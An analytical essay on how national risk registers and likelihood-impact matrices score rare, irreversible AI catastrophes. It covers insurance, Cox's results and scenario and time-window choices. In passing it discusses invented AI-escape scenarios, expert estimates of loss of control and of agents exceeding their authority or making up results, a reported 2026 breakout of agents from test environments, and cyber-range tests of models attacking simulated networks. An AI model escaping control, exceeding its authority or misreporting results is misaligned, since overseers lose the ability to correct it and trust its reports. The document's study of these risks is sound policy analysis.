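Insurance might help to prevent AI disasters, because developers would have to pay premiums and meet an insurer's conditions before any disaster happened. In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed that the state should act as the insurer and charge developers compulsory fees based on the risk they create, as estimated by a survey of experts. If the experts put a developer's chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster at 0.01% a year, the developer would pay $500 million a year. Halving the risk through better safeguards would save it $250 million a year. Trout would use the fees to help fund safety research.

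This is the most promising of the insurance proposals for extreme risks because it doesn't depend on a payout. However, it relies on the experts' estimates, and someone would have to put a price on extinction. A private insurer with a $16 billion limit would have a weaker incentive because its losses, like those of a company's owners, are capped.

Private insurers could still reduce the smaller failures, some of which share causes with the larger ones. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should encourage good practice instead of excluding AI. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover an AI agent unless staff have a tested way to switch it off.

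### Are exclusions a warning?

An exclusion mainly limits what a contract covers. Ordinary home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, but this doesn't mean a reactor is about to melt down. WR Berkley's absolute exclusion would apply to a trivial chatbot complaint as well as to a catastrophe, so it is poor evidence of which one the company fears. Some insurers may also exclude AI from a general policy because they hope to sell the cover separately.

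Narrower exclusions can be more informative. In 2006, after the SARS outbreak, American insurers introduced a standard exclusion for business losses caused by viruses. They understood that a pandemic could make businesses everywhere claim at once, though they weren't predicting Covid-19. Most of their customers took little notice until 2020, when many found they had no cover.

Chubb's exclusion of widespread incidents similarly suggests that people with money at stake find a simultaneous AI failure across many companies plausible, though not necessarily likely. It isn't evidence that they expect an AI system to escape human control. The risk of a shared failure is useful for a national register to include, since company registers tend to miss it. Officials who score such a failure shouldn't assume that insurance will pay for the recovery.

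## How likelihood-impact matrices treat rare and irreversible outcomes

An insurer can at least express an AI failure as a sum of money, but officials who enter one in a national register have to place it in a cell of a likelihood-impact matrix. The two invented disasters below are scored with the British likelihood and impact bands.

| | Dam collapse | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within the time window | 3% | 0.1% |
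| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths | 60 | 10,000 |
| Likelihood band | 3 | 1 |
| Impact band | 5 | 5 |

The AI catastrophe has an expected loss 167 times larger than the dam disaster's. But both are in the top impact band, and the AI catastrophe has the lower likelihood score, so a planner using only the matrix would deal with the dam first.

### Range compression

Any scale made of bands treats some unequal numbers as equal. Risk analysts call this range compression. It is fairly mild in the middle of the British grid and much worse at the edges.

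| Cell | Smallest expected deaths | Largest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% chance, 41–200 deaths | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1–5% chance, over 1,000 deaths | 10 | 3.5 million |
| Under 0.2% chance, over 1,000 deaths | Almost none | 138,000 |

The largest risk in the first cell is about 24 times the smallest. In the other two cells, the only upper limit is the size of the population, about 69 million. The scale stops at band 5. If officials continued its fivefold steps, band 5 would end at 5,000 deaths, ten million deaths would be in band 10, and the death of everyone in Britain would be in band 11.

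This also affects risks other than AI. In the 2026 matrix, the UK government puts a pandemic and a failure of the drinking water supply in the same cell. The pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. If 2.5% of cases died, as in an earlier Cabinet Office version, there would be about 860,000 deaths. The water failure would presumably kill far fewer people, but it reached the top band because of its effects on essential services.

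Other countries have the same difficulty. Boyd and Wilson, who surveyed national assessments, report Kohler's finding that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories roughly on the scale of Covid-19. Even those categories did not distinguish Covid-19 from a worse pandemic. When Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on nuclear war, they found its upper categories "seriously inadequate".

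The lowest likelihood band has the opposite problem, because it has no floor. It covers everything from a chance of nearly 1 in 500 down to 1 in a billion. This does little harm in the dam example, because 0.1% is near the top of the band. Nearly all the distortion there comes from the missing impact bands. But a likelihood score of 1 out of 5 looks negligible even when the disaster is large enough for the risk to matter.

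### Why band numbers don't multiply

Many organisations multiply the two scores, which would give the dam collapse 15 points and the AI catastrophe 5.

Band numbers are ordinal, meaning that they rank the bands without showing how far apart they are. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, compares multiplying the numbers to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. It finds this mistake in guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, whose example matrix implies that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

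The British bands for likelihood and deaths rise roughly fivefold at each step, so expected loss grows with the sum of the two scores. Multiplying the scores instead can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. For example, a 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths has an expected loss of 2 deaths and scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 0.5% chance of 100 deaths has an expected loss of half a death and scores 2 × 3 = 6.

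Multiplying likelihood and impact scores overrates middling risks relative to both rare catastrophes and frequent nuisances, because for any given sum, the product is largest when the two numbers are equal. For example, 3 × 3 is greater than 1 × 5, although both pairs add up to 6. Adding the scores would be better, but only for deaths, because the bands for economic cost rise tenfold at each step. No way of combining the scores can recover differences in severity within the open-ended top band.

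### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in general. He scored probability and impact from 0 to 1, defined risk as their product, and asked when a matrix would rank risks in the same order as that product.

A risk matrix can guarantee the right order for only a small share of hazard pairs. If hazards are spread evenly across a grid with two rows and two columns, the matrix can reliably rank a pair only when one hazard is high on both scales and the other is low on both, which happens for one random pair in eight. Cox puts the figure at less than 10% for typical matrices. A matrix will also put many other pairs in the right order, but a user can't tell which ones.

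A matrix can also do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse hazards happen less often. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75, and each scale divides into "low" and "high" at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 counts as medium because it is high on one scale, but its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.09. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 counts as low because it is low on both scales, but its risk is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, so anyone who used the matrix to pick the larger risk from a medium and a low hazard would always be wrong, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

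Negative correlation between frequency and severity is common in practice. Small floods happen more often than large ones, and people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this correlation in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They set severity by judgement, in powers of ten, and took frequency mostly from tests on blood donors. They found a strong negative correlation of −0.81.

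Range compression was severe, with the largest risk rated "low" about 1,000 times the smallest. But the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, and Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after generating four extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their risks were smaller than that of a common, mild virus rated low. So Cox's worst case is possible with realistic numbers, but it did not occur among the infections themselves.

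Cox's best-known result concerns the colours, usually red, yellow and green, that managers use to see which cells matter most. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the proof. The first requirement is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one.

Risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a larger impact has to go with a smaller probability. Cells have straight edges, so each curve cuts through several of them. If the expected loss is small enough, the curve passes through the green bottom-left cell and every other cell in the bottom row, since a low enough probability makes even the largest impact small on average. A red cell in that row would contain risks with smaller expected losses than some green ones, so the bottom row can't have one.

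Cox also requires that a small rise in probability and impact not take a risk from green straight to red, and that risks of equal size have the same colour as far as the grid allows. The whole bottom row must then be green, and the row above it can't contain any red. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid meets all the requirements.

A matrix that meets Cox's requirements gives the lowest priority to everything in the lowest likelihood band, however many people it would kill. But Cox's proof assumes that impact has a maximum, and the top British impact band has no stated one. The cell for a very unlikely catastrophe can hold risks with expected losses from almost nothing to 138,000 deaths, so it contains risks larger than some in any red cell and smaller than some in any green one. Cox's rules would give such a cell an intermediate colour, which is less misleading than green but gives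 a minister almost no information.

### Heavy-tailed losses

So far each risk has had one probability and one impact. In practice, the same hazard can cause small or large harms, and for some hazards a few extreme cases account for most of the average harm. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Here is an invented distribution for incidents in which an AI system escapes control.

| Severity | Share of incidents | Deaths | Contribution to the average |
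|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Serious | 9% | 1,000 | 90 |
| Very serious | 0.9% | 100,000 | 900 |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |

The average is about 11,000 deaths per incident, and 91% of it comes from one incident in a thousand. An assessor who has to draw a single dot could reasonably put it in impact band 2 (the typical incident), band 4 (the serious one) or band 5 (the average). If the assessor left out the last row as an unlikely extreme, the average would fall to about 1,000.

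Past incidents are a poor guide to a distribution like this. A record of 500 such incidents would have about a 61% chance of containing no catastrophe, and its average would then probably be around a tenth of the true average.

How much the extremes matter depends on how quickly large losses become rare. In a power law, a common model of heavy tails, the chance of a loss greater than *x* falls in proportion to *x* raised to the power −α. The worst 1% of events cause about 5% of all the harm if α is 3, and about 66% if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite in the model, and in practice it depends on the largest loss that is physically possible, which the matrix leaves out.

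Disaster deaths look heavy-tailed. According to Boyd and Wilson, the official Covid-19 toll accounts for 95% of all disaster deaths this century. The remaining 5% includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 Myanmar cyclone and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, each of which killed about 200,000 people.

Nobody has the data to say whether AI losses follow the same pattern. There is some reason to expect that they do, because copies of one system can fail together and a system that resists correction can keep doing harm. The uncertainty lines in the British register help with moderate risks, but they can't extend beyond band 5, where most of the harm would be.

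### Harm that nobody can undo

Impact scales mostly measure the size of a harm rather than whether people can recover from it. A very large disaster can still allow recovery, as when Europe rebuilt after the Second World War. But a smaller event could do permanent damage, for instance if people lost control of an AI system running essential services and could not regain control.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* explains that assessors score each kind of impact by its scope, scale and duration. Duration comes closest to irreversibility, but once an event has reached band 5, assessors have no way to record that it is also permanent. Vatanpour and colleagues adapted health service criteria that put "irreversible health effects" in the top severity band, along with any incident that leads to a death. Koessler and Schuett describe an existing AI matrix whose "catastrophic" level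 likewise covers a death or irreversible environmental damage. On these scales, irreversibility can put an outcome in the top band but doesn't distinguish it from others there.

Reversibility should affect decisions, because a reversible choice lets people correct a mistake. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose a government is considering an AI system to run the electricity grid. The system would bring £10 billion of benefits a year, but there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe and would cause £150 billion of damage in the second year. A year of testing would reveal whether it is safe.

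| Choice | First year | Second year if safe (90%) | Second year if unsafe (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | £10bn | £10bn | −£150bn | £4bn |
| Test for a year, then adopt if safe | 0 | £10bn | 0 | £9bn |
| Adopt now, with a working off switch | £10bn | £10bn | 0 | £19bn |

Adopting the system irreversibly has a positive expected value, so it looks better than never adopting it. Waiting is worth £5 billion more. The off switch adds £15 billion to the value of adopting immediately, if the government notices the danger and uses the switch in time.

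A matrix would record the irreversible choice as a 10% chance of a £150 billion loss, scored 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Ministers could not tell from that entry that a year's delay could avoid the loss, or how much they should pay for an off switch.

Waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime. If the tests revealed nothing, the government would still face the same 10% chance a year later. With only one year of benefits left to gain, it would reject the system and end up with nothing instead of £4 billion. If the tests never rejected a safe system, they would need to catch at least two-thirds of unsafe ones for the delay to be worthwhile. Delay can also remove options, for example if a hostile country builds the system first. These can be valid reasons not to wait in a particular case, but a matrix doesn't record them either.

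Human extinction would kill everyone alive and also remove every choice that people would have made in later years. Adding a higher impact band to the matrix would record the deaths but not the loss of those choices.

### When a matrix overstates a risk

These faults can also make rare disasters look too large. In the blood study, the matrix exaggerated hazards that were rarer and more severe than the virus they wrongly outranked. In Cox's example, a rare, severe hazard likewise counts as medium, while a larger risk with balanced likelihood and severity counts as low.

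The British bands can also exaggerate AI risk. Suppose an AI disaster would kill 1,100 people and has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening within the window, so its expected loss is about a ten-thousandth of a death. It would still be in the top impact band, in the same cell as the catastrophe with an expected loss of 10,000 deaths.

The matrix can understate or overstate the risk of a rare disaster, depending on the disaster's probability. The smallest risk in the cell with the dam collapse is a 1% chance of just over 1,000 deaths, or about 10 expected deaths. A disaster that killed 10 million people would have the same expected deaths at a probability of about one in a million. If its true probability is higher, its expected loss is larger than that of some risks the grid places above it. If its probability is lower, the grid has the order right and may even overstate the disaster's risk.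 The matrix therefore understates the risk of an AI catastrophe for anyone who puts the chance at even 0.01%, but not for a sceptic who thinks one is practically impossible.

### What better design can cure

People who use matrices often defend them as a way to organise a discussion. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that they can produce misleading ratings, especially when users are inexperienced or biased, but finds them very effective for getting quick results in a well-run workshop. A department that has to agree on a cell must at least say what could happen and how likely it thinks that is. Koessler and Schuett add that a clear picture makes risks easier to explain to a company's leaders and auditors. Vatanpour and colleagues advise against abandoning matrices entirely, but want them to be only one input to decisions.

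This is a good defence of using a matrix as a starting point, but a weaker defence of using its cells to decide where money goes. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people praise matrices most when they have little or no data, which is also when it is hardest to notice that a risk is in the wrong cell.

The logarithmic bands in the British register work better than equal ones. With five equal likelihood bands, each 20 percentage points wide, nearly every national risk would be in the lowest. Fivefold bands spread the risks out and keep the error within most cells to a factor of about 25.

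But readers have trouble with such scales. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, using the British likelihood bands and imaginary flood risks. In the first, some people saw a standard matrix and others read a short paragraph, and the difference in how well they compared risks was too small to distinguish from chance. People did slightly better when the matrix's cells grew larger towards the top right.

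In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues labelled the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 for some participants and 1 to 5 for the others. They told everyone that each level was five times the one before. The average score on the comparison questions was 7.61 out of 18 with the 1 to 5 labels and 10.39 with the new ones, which is still only 58%. The improvement remained when the researchers left out questions whose answers people could read straight off the new labels. The new labels also make multiplication roughly valid, because they are proportional to the quantities they stand for. The participants were members of the public, so professional planners may need less help.

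The British register's matrix now has cells that increase in size, but the register still numbers the bands from 1 to 5. Changing the numbers would have a larger effect than resizing the cells.

| Fault | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit on impact | Add bands up to the whole population | Very little, for deaths |
| No floor on likelihood | Add bands below 0.2% | Assessors may be unable to tell 0.1% from 0.01% |
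| Readers see equal steps | Label the bands 1 to 625 | Some misreading |
| Colours contradict expected loss | Follow Cox's rules | Errors involving yellow cells |
| One dot for many outcomes | Plot several versions of the risk | The shape of the tail between the dots |
| No record of permanence | Mark irreversible risks separately | How much weight to give the mark |
| Unequal risks share a cell | Use more and narrower bands | Some ties and reversals |

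Most of the remedies would take little effort. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding "global" as a top level of impact and giving impact more weight than likelihood when setting priorities. British officials already plot separate scenarios when versions of a risk would have very different effects, as they do for coastal, river and surface water floods. They could also plot a contained AI escape and a national catastrophe separately.

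However a matrix is laid out, someone still has to decide how finely to divide a risk. Koessler and Schuett warn that more detailed descriptions produce more entries, each with a lower score. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance, spread equally over 20 separate routes. Listed as one entry, it has a likelihood score of 3. If the routes are listed separately, each has a 0.1% chance and scores 1, and a matrix has no rule for combining them.

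## How the choice of scenario and time window changes the result

Before assessors can place a risk on a matrix, they have to decide which scenario to score and over how many years. Either choice can move the same risk by several bands.

### Which version of the disaster to score

British officials write a reasonable worst case by leaving out the highly unlikely extremes. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on national risk planning, describes this as a subjective judgement, with the chosen scenario somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials can therefore choose from a wide range of scenarios. Suppose there is a 30% chance of one AI escape within the time window, and the possible outcomes follow the previous section's invented distribution.

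| Version | Chance within the window | Deaths | Likelihood band | Impact band | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 27% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Serious | 2.7% | 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 27 |
| Very serious | 0.27% | 100,000 | 2 | 5 | 270 |
| Catastrophic | 0.03% | 10 million | 1 | 5 | 3,000 |

All four rows describe the same hazard, but each would fall in a different cell. An official looking for a plausible worst case would probably choose the serious or very serious version and drop the catastrophic one as a highly unlikely extreme. That choice removes 3,000 of the 3,300 expected deaths from the assessment before scoring begins.

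Planners exclude the most extreme scenarios so that preparations can be "proportionate and effective", according to the UK government guide. A health service can buy protective equipment for a bad pandemic, but preparing for one that made everybody ill at once would leave little money for today's patients. Preparations for a smaller disaster often help in a larger one too.

This is a good argument about how much equipment to buy, but a weaker one about which risks deserve the most attention, because the excluded part can contain most of the expected harm. It also works badly for prevention. No hospital could cope with ten million deaths, whatever it stockpiled, but a safeguard that stops an AI system from escaping prevents all four versions. Officials who ignore the fourth will undervalue the safeguard by a factor of about 11.

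### Covid-19 and the official worst cases

Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, published by CSS, a research centre at ETH Zurich, compares how nine European countries assessed five hazards, including pandemics. Boyd and Wilson report that Kohler found Covid-19 had already exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most of the national assessments. Yet the virus killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected, so a much worse pandemic is easy to imagine.

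In the pandemic influenza scenario in Britain's 2017 register, up to half the population would fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people would die. In its scenario for a new infectious disease, several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and by the time of a debate in the House of Lords (2023) it had killed some 211,000 people in Britain, about 2,100 times the register's upper limit for such a disease. On the current scale, 100 deaths would be in band 3 and 211,000 in band 5.

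The influenza scenario was easily large enough, so Britain's mistake was mainly to plan for a large outbreak of only one kind of virus. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the Lords committee that the government had paid "monomaniacal attention" to pandemic flu. Officials had rehearsed an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2016 and noted that they needed clearer plans for quarantine and protective equipment. An AI entry could go wrong in the same way if officials wrote a large scenario for criminals using AI but assumed that an accidental escape would be minor.

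Covid-19 is only partial evidence against excluding extreme scenarios, because some governments may have considered a worse pandemic and rejected it as too unlikely, while others may never have thought of it. Either way, their worst-case scenarios were milder than a pandemic that happened within a few years.

In Kohler's comparison, Swiss and British estimates of volcanic risk also differ by a factor of thousands. Swiss assessors put the chance of an eruption affecting their country at 1 in 70,000, while British assessors gave between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4. Much of the gap presumably comes from scoring different events, since Britain is close enough to Iceland for ash to disrupt flights. Boyd and Wilson point out that neither country mentioned the most harmful scenario, a giant eruption elsewhere in the world, which has a chance of about 1 in 625 and could devastate global agriculture.

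### Two years, five years and ten

If a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small chances, this is roughly *n* times *p*. The table uses the British likelihood bands to compare two invented risks, one with a constant chance of 0.1% a year and one that starts at 0.02% and doubles every year.

| Risk | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
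|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% a year | Just under 0.2% (band 1) | 0.5% (band 2) | Just under 1% (band 2) |
| 0.02%, doubling every year | 0.06% (band 1) | 0.6% (band 2) | 19% (band 4) |

The constant risk moves up a band when officials assess it over five years instead of two, although the danger is the same. In Britain, an AI escape with this probability would be in band 2 if officials classed it as an accident and in band 1 if they classed it as an attack.

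Over two years, the doubling risk looks less than a third as likely as the constant one. Over five years the two look about equally likely, and over ten the doubling risk is 19 times as likely. A minister who sees only the five-year scores can't tell which risk is about to get much worse. A group at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, told the Lords committee that assessors should also examine the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely.

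The 19% depends heavily on the doubling continuing. If the annual chance stopped rising after the fifth year and stayed at 0.32%, the ten-year total would be only about 2.2%, in band 3. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the office in charge of the British assessment, defended a short window by telling the committee that the direction a risk will take is more uncertain over longer periods. A ten-year figure for AI would involve a lot of guesswork, but leaving out the later years has the same effect on the score as assuming that nothing will go wrong in them. The European Commission recommends looking at least 25 to 35 years ahead, and over 30 years even the constant risk reaches 3%.

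A revised estimate can move a score as far as a change of time window can. Boyd and Wilson report that Swiss assessors put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and, after a new mathematical analysis, at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. The chance over a five-year window therefore fell from about 6% to 0.3%, or from band 4 to band 2 on the British scale. If experts revise their estimate for a natural hazard by this much, an estimate of AI risk could easily be wrong by more than it would change between a two-year and a five-year window.

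### Six hypothetical risks

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, examined how such choices affect a whole list. They invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they changed four assumptions:

- the scenario, either a challenging one or the worst case
- the time window, either one year or 50 years
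- the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one, at either 0% or 3% a year
- the decision rule, which turns the results into priorities

Boyd and Wilson write in a summary of the paper that the order of priority changed in seven of the eight analyses. The paper's final version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2023.

The time window and the discount rate can reverse a ranking, as a simpler invented example shows. One risk kills 10 people every year, while another kills nobody for 30 years and then 30 people a year.

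| Risk | Deaths in the first year | Deaths over 50 years | Over 50 years, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 500 | About 260 |
| Delayed | 0 | 600 | About 180 |

The delayed risk ranks first only if assessors look 50 years ahead and count a distant death the same as one today. At a 3% annual discount rate, a death in 50 years counts for less than a quarter of a present one. Economists have good reasons to discount money, which people can invest, but it is much less obvious that a life matters less because the person dies later. An official who picks a discount rate takes a position on this question, and readers of the finished register probably won't know that.

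The seven-out-of-eight result shows that a ranking can depend on assumptions that the evidence does not settle. It does not mean that seven-eighths of real registers have the wrong order, because Boyd and Wilson chose their six risks to demonstrate a problem. They want governments to agree on the assumptions with experts and the public before ranking the risks. This seems right, and publishing the ranking under two or three sets of assumptions would be an easy start.

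### AI over two years and over ten

The survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) asked people in business, government, universities and civil society to rate 33 global risks over both a short and a long time window. It ran in August and September 2025 and received 1,564 responses, of which the Forum used 1,302. Of those 1,302 respondents, 1,105 rated the severity of at least one risk, from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

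"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th on the two-year list, almost at the bottom, and fifth on the ten-year list, the largest rise of any risk between the two. Although the same people compiled both lists, a government that took its agenda from the ten-year list would give AI a much higher priority than one that used the two-year list.

Respondents rated how severe the impact was likely to be, so the ranks are not probabilities. The category includes harm to jobs and society, so the ranks don't measure concern about loss of control in particular. Respondents answered almost a year before AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026.

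Another question in the survey gave a different impression of the short term. When asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% of respondents (about 50 people) chose AI, which put it eighth. The severity ranking uses a simple average, so a minority who are very worried about near-term AI can have little effect on it if most others score AI low. A risk assessment that records only its experts' average view could miss such a minority too.

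### What changed after the 2021 reviews

After Covid-19 arrived, the Royal Academy of Engineering and a House of Lords committee each reviewed Britain's method for assessing national risks. The Cabinet Office commissioned the Academy's review in 2021. The assessment they reviewed used a two-year window for every risk, while the 2017 register had looked five years ahead.

The Lords committee took evidence from 85 witnesses and reported in December 2021. It found that the assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and failed to account for long-term ones. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and told the committee that officials did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood was hard to estimate.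 In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one member recalled joining the committee hoping to tackle extreme risks from new technologies such as AI, but finding that official thinking rarely went beyond two years.

The Royal Academy of Engineering later said it had made 13 recommendations. According to the University of Sheffield (2023), whose engineer led the review, the Academy's findings fed into the government's resilience framework at the end of 2022. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report.

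The method has since changed in ways that address several criticisms, though the reviews may not have been the only reason. The five-year window for non-malicious risks, the separate analysis of chronic risks and the dynamic updates, which are close to what the committee asked for, all came after the reviews. The method also now gives extra weight to the most severe impacts. This addresses a criticism from Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, who had told the committee that averaging the different kinds of impact was not meaningful.

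Malicious risks still have a two-year window, which is sensible if officials rescore them often. Otherwise, a short window is a poor fit for a fast-changing risk, because the estimate covers only the near future and soon goes out of date. The rule about worst cases has changed less, so under a longer window officials consider the same moderate version of a disaster over more years.

### Review cycles and the pace of AI

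How often officials revise a score matters as much as how far ahead they look. In the invented example of a risk that doubles every year, the five-year chance starts in band 2, reaches band 3 after one year and reaches band 4 after four. Officials who reviewed the score every year would catch both changes. If they waited four years, they would still be using the band 2 score when the risk reached band 4.

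Many official review cycles are long compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone kept doubling every five months, slightly slower than the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow enormously between reviews.

| Review cycle | Interval | Growth in task length between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| UK assessment as of 2021 | 2 years | About 28 times |
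| Risk summaries that European states send to the Commission | 3 years | About 150 times |
| US register under the 2025 order | 4 years | About 780 times |

By the end of any of these cycles, AI's capabilities would be very different from those an assessor described at the beginning. A model that can work on tasks 28 times as long isn't 28 times as dangerous, though, and the trend may slow down.

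The institute's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack, give a more concrete comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest range, unaided, in every completed run. The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack, because nobody was actively defending the network, a setup error gave them extra access, and the institute had switched off their safeguards. Still, models went from beating the easier range to beating the hardest in eight months, and the British government published its 2026 register during that time.

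Britain now updates its register at "appropriate intervals", which could mean much more often than every two years, but somebody has to decide that an update is needed. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at the environment department, told the Lords committee that officials should assess risks continuously but also keep a regular deadline, because a deadline forces them to write things down. For AI, a test result could also trigger an update. For example, officials could agree in advance to rescore the cyber entries when a model first completes the institute's hardest cyber range.

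### If transformative AI is close

If transformative AI is close, short time windows don't explain why registers leave out AI catastrophe. A five-year window that opens in December 2026 runs until December 2031, and the shorter forecasts for transformative AI fall well inside it. British officials already use a five-year window for accidents. Under that window, someone who accepts those forecasts and sees a 2% chance of a national catastrophe from AI by December 2031 should put the risk in band 3.

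A low likelihood does not keep a risk out of the current register. The time window may have mattered more in 2021, when officials chose risks by how likely they were to occur within two years. Today it mainly affects the score a risk receives once someone has decided to assess it.

Boyd and Wilson estimate that several existential risks have a larger expected loss than all the risks that national assessments usually include, even over a one-year window and counting only people alive today. Their estimates rely on very uncertain probabilities, so a sceptic could reject them. But if they are even roughly right, a government can justify including these risks without looking far ahead or caring about the distant future.

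A longer window would matter more to officials who expect dangerous AI to arrive later. Suppose the danger begins in 2035 and the safeguards take seven years to build. Work has to start by the beginning of 2028, but a five-year assessment won't include 2035 until the beginning of 2031, three years too late. For a risk like this, the window should be at least as long as the preparations take.

For AI, though, the choice of scenario may well do more harm than the choice of window. Extending the window from two years to five multiplies the expected loss by about 2.5 for a constant risk and by about 10 for the invented doubling risk. Leaving the catastrophic version out of the AI escape example divides the expected loss by 11, and even a 50-year window would then include only the smaller disasters.

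## Where expert estimates would place AI on a national matrix

The last two sections used invented probabilities for AI disasters. Two groups of researchers have asked experts to estimate such probabilities, on scales close enough to Britain's to show where the answers would fall on its matrix.

### The Australian stress test

In 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, called for a pause on guardrails for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. The charity Good Ancestors responded with its AI Legislation Stress Test. Its creators' article in The Strategist, *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), explains that the test used the British method because Australia doesn't publish a national risk assessment.

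The 64 panel members had expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. Many worked at leading universities, law firms and AI labs, according to the Australians for AI Safety press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). For each of five threats, they judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, and how severe that harm would be if it occurred.

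The test used the same five bands of deaths as the British register, from 1–8 up to more than 1,000, but gave them different names. "Moderate" is the third level in Britain, as the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* shows, but the second in the Australian test. There it starts at 9 deaths or A$20 million (about £10 million), so the electricity supplier's £20 million billing error would have met the financial threshold.

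Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government on cyber security, gives the results as shares of the panel.

| Threat | What goes wrong | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm at least 55% likely | Catastrophic if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | An agent botches its task or makes up results | 78% | 71% | – |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent pursues the wrong goal or exceeds its authority | 80% | 47% | 9% |
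| Open-weight misuse | Someone removes the safeguards from a published model | 86% | 52% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps people hack or build weapons | 84% | 33% | 42% |
| Loss of control | A lab can't contain a model that copies or improves itself | 93% | 18% | 54% |

The panel's top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. The typical estimate was a 40–50% chance of harm within five years, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion of damage a year. The British matrix would put that in band 5 for likelihood and band 4 for impact. British officials would probably class the threat as malicious and assess it over two years instead. If the risk is constant over time, a 45% chance over five years is about 21% over two, which lowers the likelihood to band 4.

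Experts typically gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of happening within five years and rated the harm as catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or more than A$20 billion of damage. Those estimates would put it in band 4 for likelihood and band 5 for impact.

### Is loss of control comparable to a pandemic?

A pandemic is in the same cell. Pulse Today's *Novel flu and coronavirus infections remain greatest health security threats* reports that the UK Health Security Agency also rates pandemic flu or a new coronavirus as having a 5–25% chance and catastrophic impact. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) names a pandemic as one of the two most severe risks in the 2026 register. The Strategist therefore describes losing control of AI as comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

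But the 10–20% is the chance of moderate or greater harm, which includes an incident that kills nine people, while the British figure for a pandemic is the chance of one very large scenario. To compare the two, an assessor needs to know what share of harmful loss-of-control incidents would be catastrophic. The next table shows the chance of a catastrophic incident for several possible shares, assuming a 15% chance of at least moderate harm.

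| Share of harmful incidents that are catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe in five years | British likelihood band |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | 4 |
| 20% | 3% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.75% | 2 |
| 1% | 0.15% | 1 |

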